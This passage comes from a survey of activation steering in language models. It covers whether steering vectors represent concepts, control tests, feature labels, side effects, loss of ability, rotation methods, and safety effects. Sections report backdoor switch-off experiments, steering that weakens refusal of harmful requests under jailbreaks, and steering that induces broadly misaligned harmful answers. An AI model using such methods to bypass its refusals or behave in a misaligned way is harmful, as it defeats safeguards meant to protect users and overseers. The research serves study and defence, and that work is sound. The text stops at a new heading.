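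### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for writing code

The 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes a more extreme case, starting from a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. The model would normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but with the vector it responded to the question by writing a Python class called "Bomb". The experimenter then used gradient descent to train replacement vectors to add at layer 8. Each had to be perpendicular to the original and to all earlier replacements, while reproducing the average hidden state that the original produced at layer 16.

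The model's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, and the search produced 1,558 vectors before further ones began shrinking to zero. Most of the vectors found first, up to the high 800s, made the model write code and also worked on other prompts. The later ones mostly produced refusals or plain compliance with the request.

The layers above must process these vectors non-linearly, because ignored directions alone can't explain this. If those layers were linear, the average of several vectors with the same effect would have that effect too. For example, a map that adds the two coordinates gives 1 for (1, 0), for (0, 1) and for their average, (0.5, 0.5). But averaging the first 20 replacements produced an ordinary refusal, and averaging the first three produced compliance in prose. This non-linearity makes it hard to maintain that each vector represents code.

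One of the two explanations in the post is that the model may store a common concept in several directions, so that it can use whichever interferes least with everything else in the state. This would fit the finding that a vector that made the model talk like an alien species had far fewer close substitutes, but 800 copies seem far more than the model would need for this.

Alternatively, the replacements may be adversarial, meaning that they are artificial states that make the model write code but never occur in normal use. The replacements were much longer than the original vector, and those rescaled to its length no longer produced code. However, the search did not penalise length, so shorter replacements may exist.

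### One vector with several effects

In Hewitt's experiments from November 2026, a single vector steers for four tasks, one at each of four strengths. This creates the opposite problem for the uniqueness premise. By the argument from cheerfulness, the vector would represent negative sentiment at one strength and something else at the other three.

A very small network can reproduce Hewitt's other result, two task vectors whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. Let x and y be the two numbers in a hidden state that starts at (0, 0), and suppose the next layer has three units:

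A = max(0, x − y)

B = max(0, y − x)

C = max(0, x + y − 1)

| Vector added | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One vector activates only A and another only B, but their sum activates only C. Strength also matters, since doubling (1, 0) to (2, 0) activates C as well as A. The network is ordinary, since setting negative values to zero is a standard operation.

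One could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent can find directions the model never uses, whereas a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder starts from hidden states the model produces.

Hewitt disagrees and argues that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving quality. Hewitt wants anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear.

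The point about averages is fair, but the point about performance is weaker because the dispute is over whether good steering is evidence of representation. A vector could be called natural if ordinary hidden states often have a large component along it when the concept is present. The post on code vectors proposes testing this by letting the model write code many times without steering and checking whether any of the replacement vectors are strongly present in its hidden states. Hewitt's vectors might fail such a test, but so might some differences of means.

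### What counts as a fair control

Even if other vectors can produce the same behaviour, v should at least do better than vectors unrelated to the concept. Some vectors fail even this test. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. A direction from a probe meant to detect such behaviour worked no better than random directions, but one built from the trigger itself did.

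However, comparing a vector with random directions is a weak test. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined what this test can and can't rule out. (This is Daming Luo, not the Jinqi Luo of PaCE.) They built a difference-of-means vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and measured its effect as the change in the model's preference between two answers on 128 questions.

They then built 960 control vectors, 320 of each of these types:

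- random directions
- random directions within the eight dimensions in which the hidden states vary most
- sign-flipped vectors, made from the same pairs of texts as v, but with the sign of each pair's difference reversed at random before averaging

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the researchers set each vector's strength to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They measured the change with KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

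The real vector's average effect was 4.23.

| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls | Controls that beat v | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector, v, clearly beat the random directions, but four sign-flipped vectors beat it, too many to meet the study's strict 1 per cent threshold. All four had cosines above 0.8 with v, so they were close copies of the vector they were supposed to test.

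The cheerfulness example shows how this happens. Its two differences were (2, 3) and (2, −3), with an average of (2, 0). Flipping neither gives back the original vector, flipping both gives its exact opposite, and flipping just one gives (0, 3) or (0, −3). More pairs do not necessarily solve the problem. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is roughly

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

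where dᵢ is the difference for one pair and u is v rescaled to length 1. The number of pairs cancels out. If most of each difference lies along v, random signs will often produce something close to v or −v. On Qwen, A was 0.61 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58.

The full set of controls shows how the effect depends on direction. The table groups them by their cosine with v.

| Average cosine with v | Share of v's effect |
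|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The exact opposite of v had an effect of −3.90, so v's effect depends on its direction and isn't just the result of a generic disturbance. But a vector with a cosine of only 0.3 to v had almost three quarters of v's effect. Outperforming random directions is therefore weak evidence that v is the right direction, since many directions well away from v would outperform them too. The result comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the controls in each group differ in more than their cosine to v.

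Luo and colleagues' full test also requires a vector to beat the controls on the questions where it performs worst. The anti-sycophancy vector failed this requirement against all three types of control, but a vector for continuing English text in French passed the full test on both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Did the model become more truthful?

A vector can pass every comparison with other directions and still be misnamed. For example, a vector that makes a model less sycophantic should make it correct users who are wrong, but so would a vector that makes it contradict everybody.

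To distinguish correcting mistakes from disagreeing in general, Luo and colleagues wrote prompts about 64 facts in two versions, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They applied the vectors to Qwen and DeepSeek and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vector raised the score for correcting a mistaken user. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as one would expect from a vector for disagreement.

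The exception was Qwen's preference score for choosing between complete answers, which moved in the right direction, although the model's accuracy with mistaken users fell from 79.7 to 78.1 per cent. In a separate test on 1,024 new factual claims, Qwen's average preference also rose, but accuracy did not reliably improve on any of three models.

Three people rated the models' written answers. DeepSeek's vector increased correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points without harming its answers to users who were right. Qwen had the better forced-choice result, but its gain in written answers was less than 2 points and could easily be chance.

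Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors from descriptions of risk-takers. The vectors changed how models described themselves but not how they gambled, which raises the same problem.

### Labels and causes

Researchers usually label a feature based on the texts that activate it most and then check the label by steering, but one steering run at one strength can be misleading.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features labelled as AI self-disclaimers, remarks such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings." In Gemma-2-2B, 97 per cent of unsteered answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Subtracting the vector for such a feature at a strength of 200, about a quarter of the length of a typical hidden state, reduced this to 61 per cent. The drop fits the label, but the model also began to speak as "we", which the label gives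 no reason to expect. This collective voice appeared in 6 per cent of answers before steering and in all of them afterwards, and the text remained as varied as before.

In Qwen3-1.7B, adding a disclaimer feature had the opposite effect from the one its label suggests:

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

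At a strength of 500, the model often replaced disclaimers with musings about contemplation and the nature of thought, but much of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of 96 answers met the researchers' standard for intact text, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so damage to the text may explain part of the change. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for similar switches and found no other convincing case. The Gemma result is therefore a clear example of an unreliable label, but not evidence that most labels are unreliable in this way.

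The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found and the separate input and output scores from Arad and colleagues both indicate that what activates a unit can differ from what it contributes.

A vector can steer a model even if its interpretation is wrong, and a convincing interpretation doesn't guarantee that the vector will steer. The post *Dreaming Vectors* gives a single example of the second problem. It tested an activation oracle, a model that reads another model's hidden states and reports which concepts they contain. The oracle identified two vectors as the same concept, but only one of them steered the model towards that concept.

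Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared labels and effects on a larger scale. If a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing it into sparse autoencoder features should reveal the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. This is strong evidence that steering vectors and labelled features don't match, but it doesn't show why. The labels may be wrong, the concept may be spread over other features, and autoencoders can misread steering vectors for the reasons given earlier.

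### Which claims survive

Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one is enough to show that adding v at a given strength changes a given behaviour on certain prompts. An operator who wants cheerful text needs no further evidence, provided the side effects are acceptable. Venkatesh and Kurapath also accept that steering works for control, and object only to what people infer from it about representation.

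The claim that the effect depends on direction is stronger, and the anti-sycophancy vector on Qwen supports it. To show that the model represents the concept along v, a researcher would need most of the following:

- Control vectors that disturb unrelated prompts as much as v does. They should include random directions and vectors built from the same texts with scrambled labels, and the researcher should report their cosines with v.
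- Vectors for other concepts. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features together, Qwen put meaningless placeholder codes into 7 of 72 answers, mostly recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. Five other sets of three features, suppressed equally strongly, never did so in 360 answers, although they often damaged the text in other ways.
- A range of strengths in both directions, to find out whether more of the vector gives more of the same behaviour.
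- Prompts on which the concept and its likeliest substitutes lead to different answers, such as those with mistaken and correct users.
- New data, with a check on what the model writes or decides as well as on its preference between two fixed answers.
- A vector with a known effect, if the result is negative, to show that the test could have detected one.
- Evidence from ordinary text without steering. The component along v should rise when the concept is present, and removing it should weaken the behaviour that normally goes with the concept.

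Ordinary text provides the most direct evidence that a model uses a direction for a concept, because the model reaches those states without steering. Conclusions from this evidence can still be wrong, since removing one direction also removes part of every concept that overlaps with it. Even a vector that passes every test may be only one of several directions the model uses for the concept.

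## Unintended changes in abilities and behaviour

A side effect of steering is a change in any behaviour or ability other than the one the operator set out to change. Operators have good reason to care about side effects even if they do not care what the vector represents. Side effects are easy to confuse with a failure to steer, too much of the target behaviour, or a general loss of coherence.

Suppose an operator steers a customer-service model towards short answers. Steering has failed if the answers stay as long as before, and it has overshot if the model gives a one-word reply to a customer who needs three sentences. If the model writes "refund refund refund", the text has lost coherence, and nearly every other score will fall as a result. Steering has had a side effect if the answers are short and readable but no longer warn customers about deadlines.

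An automatic measure can fail to distinguish overshooting from incoherence. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards shorter reasoning. The reasoning became 12 to 30 per cent shorter, depending on the model, before steering failed abruptly and models ended their answers without writing anything. Counting tokens alone would make these empty answers appear the most successful, so Bhandari and Wade excluded every steering strength at which more than a tenth of the answers failed.

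Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on how the operator defines the target. If a model steered towards brevity gives fewer examples, that could be an unwanted result or simply part of being brief. Side effects can also be welcome. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these improvements, so the gains did not come from just any small disturbance.

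### Steering each behaviour and measuring all the others

Most studies look for side effects on a few benchmarks chosen in advance. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, instead measured how steering each of dozens of behaviours affected every other one. Their list has 67 behaviours, including empathy, asking for clarification, fixing bugs with minimal changes and strictness of refusal. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B as follows:

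1. They computed a difference of means for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, and kept the vectors that reliably changed their own behaviour. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.
2. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths, from subtraction to addition, at which the text stayed readable.
3. At five strengths within that range, each model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts covered ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests, so that each behaviour had an occasion to appear.
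4. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, in most cases from 1 to 4.

For each combination of steered behaviour, measured behaviour and prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings at the five strengths, as they did to calculate steerability. They averaged the slopes over all prompts to get each entry in the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying an entry by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in rating. For example, if the average slope for empathy is 5 and the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04, the side effect on empathy is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points.

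An entry counts as a significant side effect if its slopes are consistent enough across prompts to pass a statistical test corrected for the thousands of entries tested.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in rating points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

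Side effects are therefore common, but most are small. Their sizes are measured as the change between fully subtracting the vector and fully adding it. Only adding the vector covers about half of that range, which would make the median side effect little more than 0.1 points on a four-point scale. A user would hardly notice one change of that size, though a typical vector causes more than twenty at once.

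Some of the largest effects occurred on the smaller Gemma model. Steering towards clear explanations of why a request is restricted raised initiative, the habit of making unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points. The number of behaviours a vector affected ranged from 9 for detecting harmful intent to 36 for initiative.

A random direction changed ratings by only about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the normal strength, but this control covered just six entries.

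The reliability of the judge is a bigger uncertainty. A second judge from another model family ranked a subset of the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. The check against human opinion was much weaker. One of the researchers, without seeing the judge's scores, corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours. The correlation between the corrected ratings and the judge's scores reached the target of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The two language models therefore agree closely, but it is unclear how well the measurements match what a reader would see.

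### One pattern behind most of the variation

On all three models, a single pattern explains about 64 per cent of the variance in the cross-effect matrix. In such a pattern, each steered behaviour i has one number aᵢ, each measured behaviour j has one number bⱼ, and the side effect is roughly

aᵢ × bⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much vector i makes answers more elaborate, and bⱼ is how strongly behaviour j is associated with elaborate answers. For example, a vector with a = 0.5 raises the use of examples by 0.4 if b = 0.8 for that behaviour, and lowers punchiness by 0.3 if b = −0.6. A vector for terse answers has a negative value of a, so it lowers the use of examples and raises punchiness.

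This pattern is not explained by the judge rating long answers higher on everything. It remained as strong when Ong and colleagues removed the statistical effect of length from the ratings. It was also absent from unsteered answers, where the largest pattern in the ratings explained at most 10 per cent of the variance. Overlapping definitions do not explain the side effects either. Pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary text accounted for 12 to 17 per cent of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs.

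An operator can thus expect many vectors to make a model wordier or terser in addition to their intended effect. But this pattern explains the large side effects better than the small ones, and close to half of the individual side effects are due more to other factors. On the Gemma models, these include most effects on safety behaviour, so checking that answers are still their normal length is a poor way to tell whether refusals have changed.

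### Why similar vectors need not have similar effects

Researchers often look for likely side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. For example, if the vectors for thoroughness and for admitting uncertainty point in similar directions, steering towards one should also increase the other.

However, cosine similarity is symmetric, whereas side effects are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. There were 39 such pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen. A stricter test confirmed all 39 on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 it could check on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of the 53 on Qwen.

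No symmetric measure can be right about both halves of such a pair. The elaboration pattern can't account for them either. If it were the only source of effects, multiplying the two side effects would give

(a₁b₂)(a₂b₁) = (a₁b₁)(a₂b₂)

The right-hand side is the product of the two vectors' effects on their target behaviours. If both vectors work, these effects are positive, so the two side effects would have to have the same sign.

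Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict side effects from cosine similarity and tested it on behaviours left out of the fit. It explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variance on the three models. The best of several corrected versions reached 23 per cent, but the best version differed between models and could be identified only from the measured side effects.

Asymmetry is only part of the explanation, since most pairs of behaviours that affect each other have effects with matching signs. Cosine similarity also ignores what later layers do to a vector. It compares the directions for producing two behaviours, but a side effect depends on how one vector changes the evidence of another behaviour in the text.

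### Forecasting side effects without steering

The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues propose deals with both problems. It uses between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full matrix. From these answers it learns two things:

- a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's rating from the hidden state a few layers above the point where steering takes place
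- a matrix W that predicts this later hidden state from the one at the steering layer

The forecast for the effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is then

rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

W propagates the steering vector through the layers, and the probe measures how strongly the result expresses behaviour j. Because each behaviour has separate vectors for steering and detection, the predicted effect of steering one behaviour on another can differ from the predicted effect in reverse.

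For example, suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and for admitting uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Suppose also that W turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and that the probes are (1, −0.4) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for admitting uncertainty. Steering towards thoroughness then changes the score for admitting uncertainty by 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Steering towards admitting uncertainty changes the thoroughness score by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4.

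The researchers tested the method on vectors whose side effects had been withheld from it. The rank correlations in the table measure how well each method ranked a new vector's side effects, from the most suppressed behaviour to the most amplified. The sign results cover the 10% of cases where each method predicted the largest effects.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
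| Rank correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation, copying the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Correct signs, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Correct signs, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |

The forecast predicts signs better than always guessing the more common sign, which would be right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. But its advantage over cosine similarity in predicting signs is small enough to be due to chance. Its advantage is clearer in ranking side effects and in covering behaviours that have no working steering vector, which cosine similarity can't assess. The correlations apply only to behaviours that the probes detected reliably, and they were lower across all 67 behaviours.

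The forecast is worse at predicting how large a side effect will be, and it flagged only about a fifth of the large ones. How much a behaviour changes depends mostly on the behaviour itself, since some respond to almost any vector. Listing the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors found the large effects more often than the forecast did, but this requires measurements for those other vectors. A forecast can help decide which behaviours to check first, but those with low predictions still need checking.

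### Loss of general ability

Side effects on ability are easier to measure because exam questions have correct answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply beyond that. At the extremes, the model sometimes became unusable. A test of medical questions gave similar results.

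The safe range was the same for all 29 features, which suggests that steering strength matters more than the concept. A possible reason, according to *Why Steering Works*, is that training exposes later layers only to certain hidden states, and strong enough steering in any direction produces states that those layers never learned to process. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), MMLU accuracy likewise fell as steering towards "evil" grew stronger.

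The loss can be very small when steering is moderate. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models towards or away from moral values and tested them on 2,000 MMLU questions, the same kind of check that Chen and colleagues used for persona vectors. No model lost more than 2.25 percentage points at the strengths used in the main experiments, far less than the 14 points that the smaller Llama 2 lost with vector addition in the PaCE experiments.

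How much steering harms other abilities depends partly on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared several ways of making the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 more honest. One lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points, while another kept it within about 3 points of the unsteered model's. The first method steers hidden states that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. In this model, neutral text also fell on that side, so the method strongly altered the hidden states for exam questions unrelated to honesty.

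Steering can also damage some abilities more than others. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) aimed to make models judge an argument by its form and ignore whether its content sounds plausible. Scores on factual subjects fell sharply, while scores on formal logic often held up better. The vector may suppress the content that factual questions depend on. Because the losses are uneven, an average over all subjects can hide a serious loss in some of them.

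A benchmark such as MMLU can entirely miss the damage caused by steering. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments, steering only the last token did not change MMLU accuracy at any strength, while steering every token reduced it from 80 to 36 per cent. The model answers an MMLU question in a single step, so last-token steering acts only once. In a long answer, it acts again on each new token.

For this reason, Bhandari and Wade used GSM8K word problems, which the model has to work through in writing. They measured accuracy at the steering strength that produced a set fraction, between 30 and 50 per cent, of the greatest effect. Steering for sentiment caused almost no loss of accuracy. However, they looked for a fraction at which the uncompressed model lost less than 10 percentage points, and excluded runs where no such fraction existed, which favoured finding a small loss. For comparison, compressing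 Mistral-7B to four bits per weight lowered its accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent without any steering.

Prompting usually does less harm than steering. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared an automatic feature-steering tool with prompts that asked for traits such as humour. Prompting gave the highest MMLU accuracy on both models, 66 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 87 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter one, and left coherence at its normal level. Combining the two methods produced the strongest traits in most cases, but median coherence fell to about 2 out of 5.

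Steering can have larger side effects when users write in a language other than English. Yang and colleagues built interventions for Gemma-2-2B and compared their effects on English prompts with their effects on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. The table shows how ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, changed relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
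|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Imitating the prompt, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The concept carried over almost completely, but answers strayed further from the question. With a difference-of-means vector, the loss of relevance more than doubled. Testing only in English would therefore have shown that the vector works but missed much of the loss of relevance for users of other languages.

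### Social bias and political opinions

Anthropic mainly studied whether feature steering could reduce social bias. It tested steering strengths within the safe range on BBQ, a set of questions that measures how much a model relies on stereotypes, and on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

Steering a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias had effects beyond those its label suggests. Raising the feature's strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent. An operator who relied on the label and raised the strength to make the model more alert to gender bias would have worsened both scores.

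The political features had similar effects. Over the same range, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as intended. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, whereas a feature for immigration itself raised it by only 3.9. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to be active in texts about immigration, so this side effect could not have been predicted from its activity there. Perhaps these opinions often occur together in the training text and the model has learned the association.

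Two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting several perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, a side effect that most operators would want. Raising the strength of the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent without lowering accuracy on the benchmark. The neutrality feature may have lowered accuracy slightly.

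These results cover only 29 of the model's millions of features. They also rely on only ten sampled answers per question, so small changes are unreliable. Anthropic also tried changing the model's political answers with prompts and found off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering. That experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that a side effect of steering is not necessarily a reason to prefer a prompt.

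### Refusal, honesty and social behaviour

Steering towards one safety goal can work against another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to change how often they gave harmful, invented or biased answers. They then measured the effect on everything else in a collection of 17 datasets. They summarise the side effects in one number, entanglement, which is

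√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

over all datasets outside the target area. If three scores change by 3, −4 and 0 points, entanglement is √(25/3), or about 2.9. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, so the number also counts improvements.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case. Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, by slightly over 10 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 per cent on the other two models. The social behaviours included sycophancy, favouring certain brands and needlessly prolonging a conversation. Individual results could be much worse than these averages; one social score worsened by 76 per cent.

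The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. Steering against answers that contradict a given text made Gemma-2-2B choose more left-leaning opinions and Llama more right-leaning ones, so an operator can't assume that a side effect measured on one model will go in the same direction on another. Steering to reduce reliance on stereotypes could make Qwen more likely to agree with openly toxic statements.

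The entanglement averages come from the default setting, in which the researchers first rejected vectors that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled, and the political shifts were especially large. The Qwen result on toxic statements comes from a third setting, which had no filter but steered only on selected prompts.

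Steering towards harmless concepts can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, which is the side effect with the most obvious risks. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how often six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters gave unsafe answers while steered towards unrelated traits. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points in either direction, although in one case it raised the rate from 4 to 42 per cent. When the requests also contained a simple jailbreak, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

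The averages are much lower than these maximums. Averaged over all vectors and strengths, the rate changed by 1.5 to 4.2 points on plain requests, depending on the model, and by 1.4 to 20.6 points with a jailbreak. Some vectors made models more resistant to attack, but one that strengthened refusal also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap between the steering vector and a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. For one type of jailbreak, this overlap explained at least 85 per cent of the variance in the vectors' effects on five of the six models, but almost none on the smallest model.

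Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on how strictly the model refused. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues measured success under a jailbreak and reported the attack for which the relationship was clearest. Their statistics imply that they tested only about nine vectors per model, so two or three extreme ones could produce a strong correlation. Ong and colleagues tested about fifty vectors per model, but they used no jailbreaks and relied on a judge's ratings of strictness, averaged over all six kinds of prompt, only one of which was borderline-harmful.

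A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that overlap is a cause but not the main one. When they removed the refusal direction from the vectors before steering, the average change in unsafe answers shrank by only about 15 to 25 per cent on the five larger models. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) points to evidence that refusal depends on several directions, so removing one leaves the others in place. A low cosine similarity with a single refusal direction is therefore poor evidence that a vector is safe.

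In Qwen, the only model family that Li and colleagues tested at several sizes, a given overlap had a larger effect in larger models. The effect was almost zero at 3 billion parameters and greatest at 32 billion. However, even the 32-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and one family is not enough to establish a trend.

### Broad misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering can also cause it. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether steering towards a narrow task has such broad effects.

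Their vectors captured what changed inside a model when it was trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples. Steering the original model with them produced harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer for harmfulness and for coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was harmful and its coherence score was above 50. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

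| Steering strength | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2.5 | 37.38% |
| 3 | 12.78% |
| 5 | 0% |

At a strength of 1, the model was almost always safe and its average coherence was 94. It appeared even safer at a strength of 5, but the strong steering had left it almost unable to write coherent text, harmful or not. Average coherence fell to 4.3, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. Someone who tested only these two strengths would have concluded that the vector was harmless.

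The effect appeared in all six models tested, from three families, although its size varied greatly. Vectors derived in the same way from training on secure code did not cause a comparable increase in misalignment. The effect therefore depends on what the vector was derived from, and it does not show that steering in general makes models misaligned.

The name "emergent misalignment" is also questionable here. Both benchmarks in the study consist of harmful requests, and a model can fail them because it refuses less often. Betley and colleagues had stressed that this differs from emergent misalignment, since their models often still refused direct harmful requests but gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues' results clearly show a broad loss of refusal. Showing that steering also changes a model's apparent values would require questions that don't ask for anything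 harmful.

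## Methods that limit unintended changes

PaCE limits side effects by removing only the undesirable concepts from a sparse code. Other methods need no list of named concepts. While steering, they try to hold constant the length of the hidden state, the readings for other concepts, or the states of prompts that need no steering. Anything a method does not hold constant can still change, and most researchers have checked for only a few of these possible changes.

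### Rotating the hidden state

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Rotation methods turn the state towards the concept direction and keep its length the same. Let r be the length of the hidden state h, let s be the concept direction (of length 1), and let n be a vector of length 1 along the part of h that is perpendicular to s. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write the rotated state as

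new h = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) n)

where γ is the cosine that the new state should have with s.

Suppose the model's hidden state is h = (3, 4) and the steering direction is s = (1, 0). The state has length 5 and a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with s. Rotating h to raise the cosine to 0.8 gives (4, 3), which still has length 5. Adding 2.33s to h instead gives (5.33, 4), which points in the same direction as (4, 3) but has length 6.67. Rotation towards s therefore shrinks the part of the state perpendicular to s, here from 4 to 3, while addition leaves that part unchanged and lengthens the state.

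The usual argument for rotation is that models represent concepts by the direction of a hidden state, not its length. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. When they rescaled every state to the same length, linear probes detected the concepts about as well as before. Probes given only the length did little better than chance.

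But length still affects how well the model writes. The researchers compared rotation with a form of addition that adjusts the strength for each token, so that both methods reach the same direction. Under strong steering, rotation lowered MMLU accuracy more than addition did, and it caused a larger rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They then changed the length of the rotated states as well. At γ = 0.7, making them 20 per cent longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. That was the largest increase they tried, so a larger one might work better.

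Longer states may help because they limit how far later layers can react to the steering. Most models rescale states before each layer, so the next layer receives the same input whatever the state's length, but its own contribution has less weight relative to a longer state and turns it less. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered state of fixed length has too little room left for other information. This can't be the whole explanation, because lengthening a state doesn't change how it is divided between the concept and everything else.

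The experiment steered each model at one layer and measured damage with encyclopedia passages and 300 MMLU questions. Neither test would show that a model had become more sycophantic or had stopped giving warnings.

### COAST: choosing the least disruptive state

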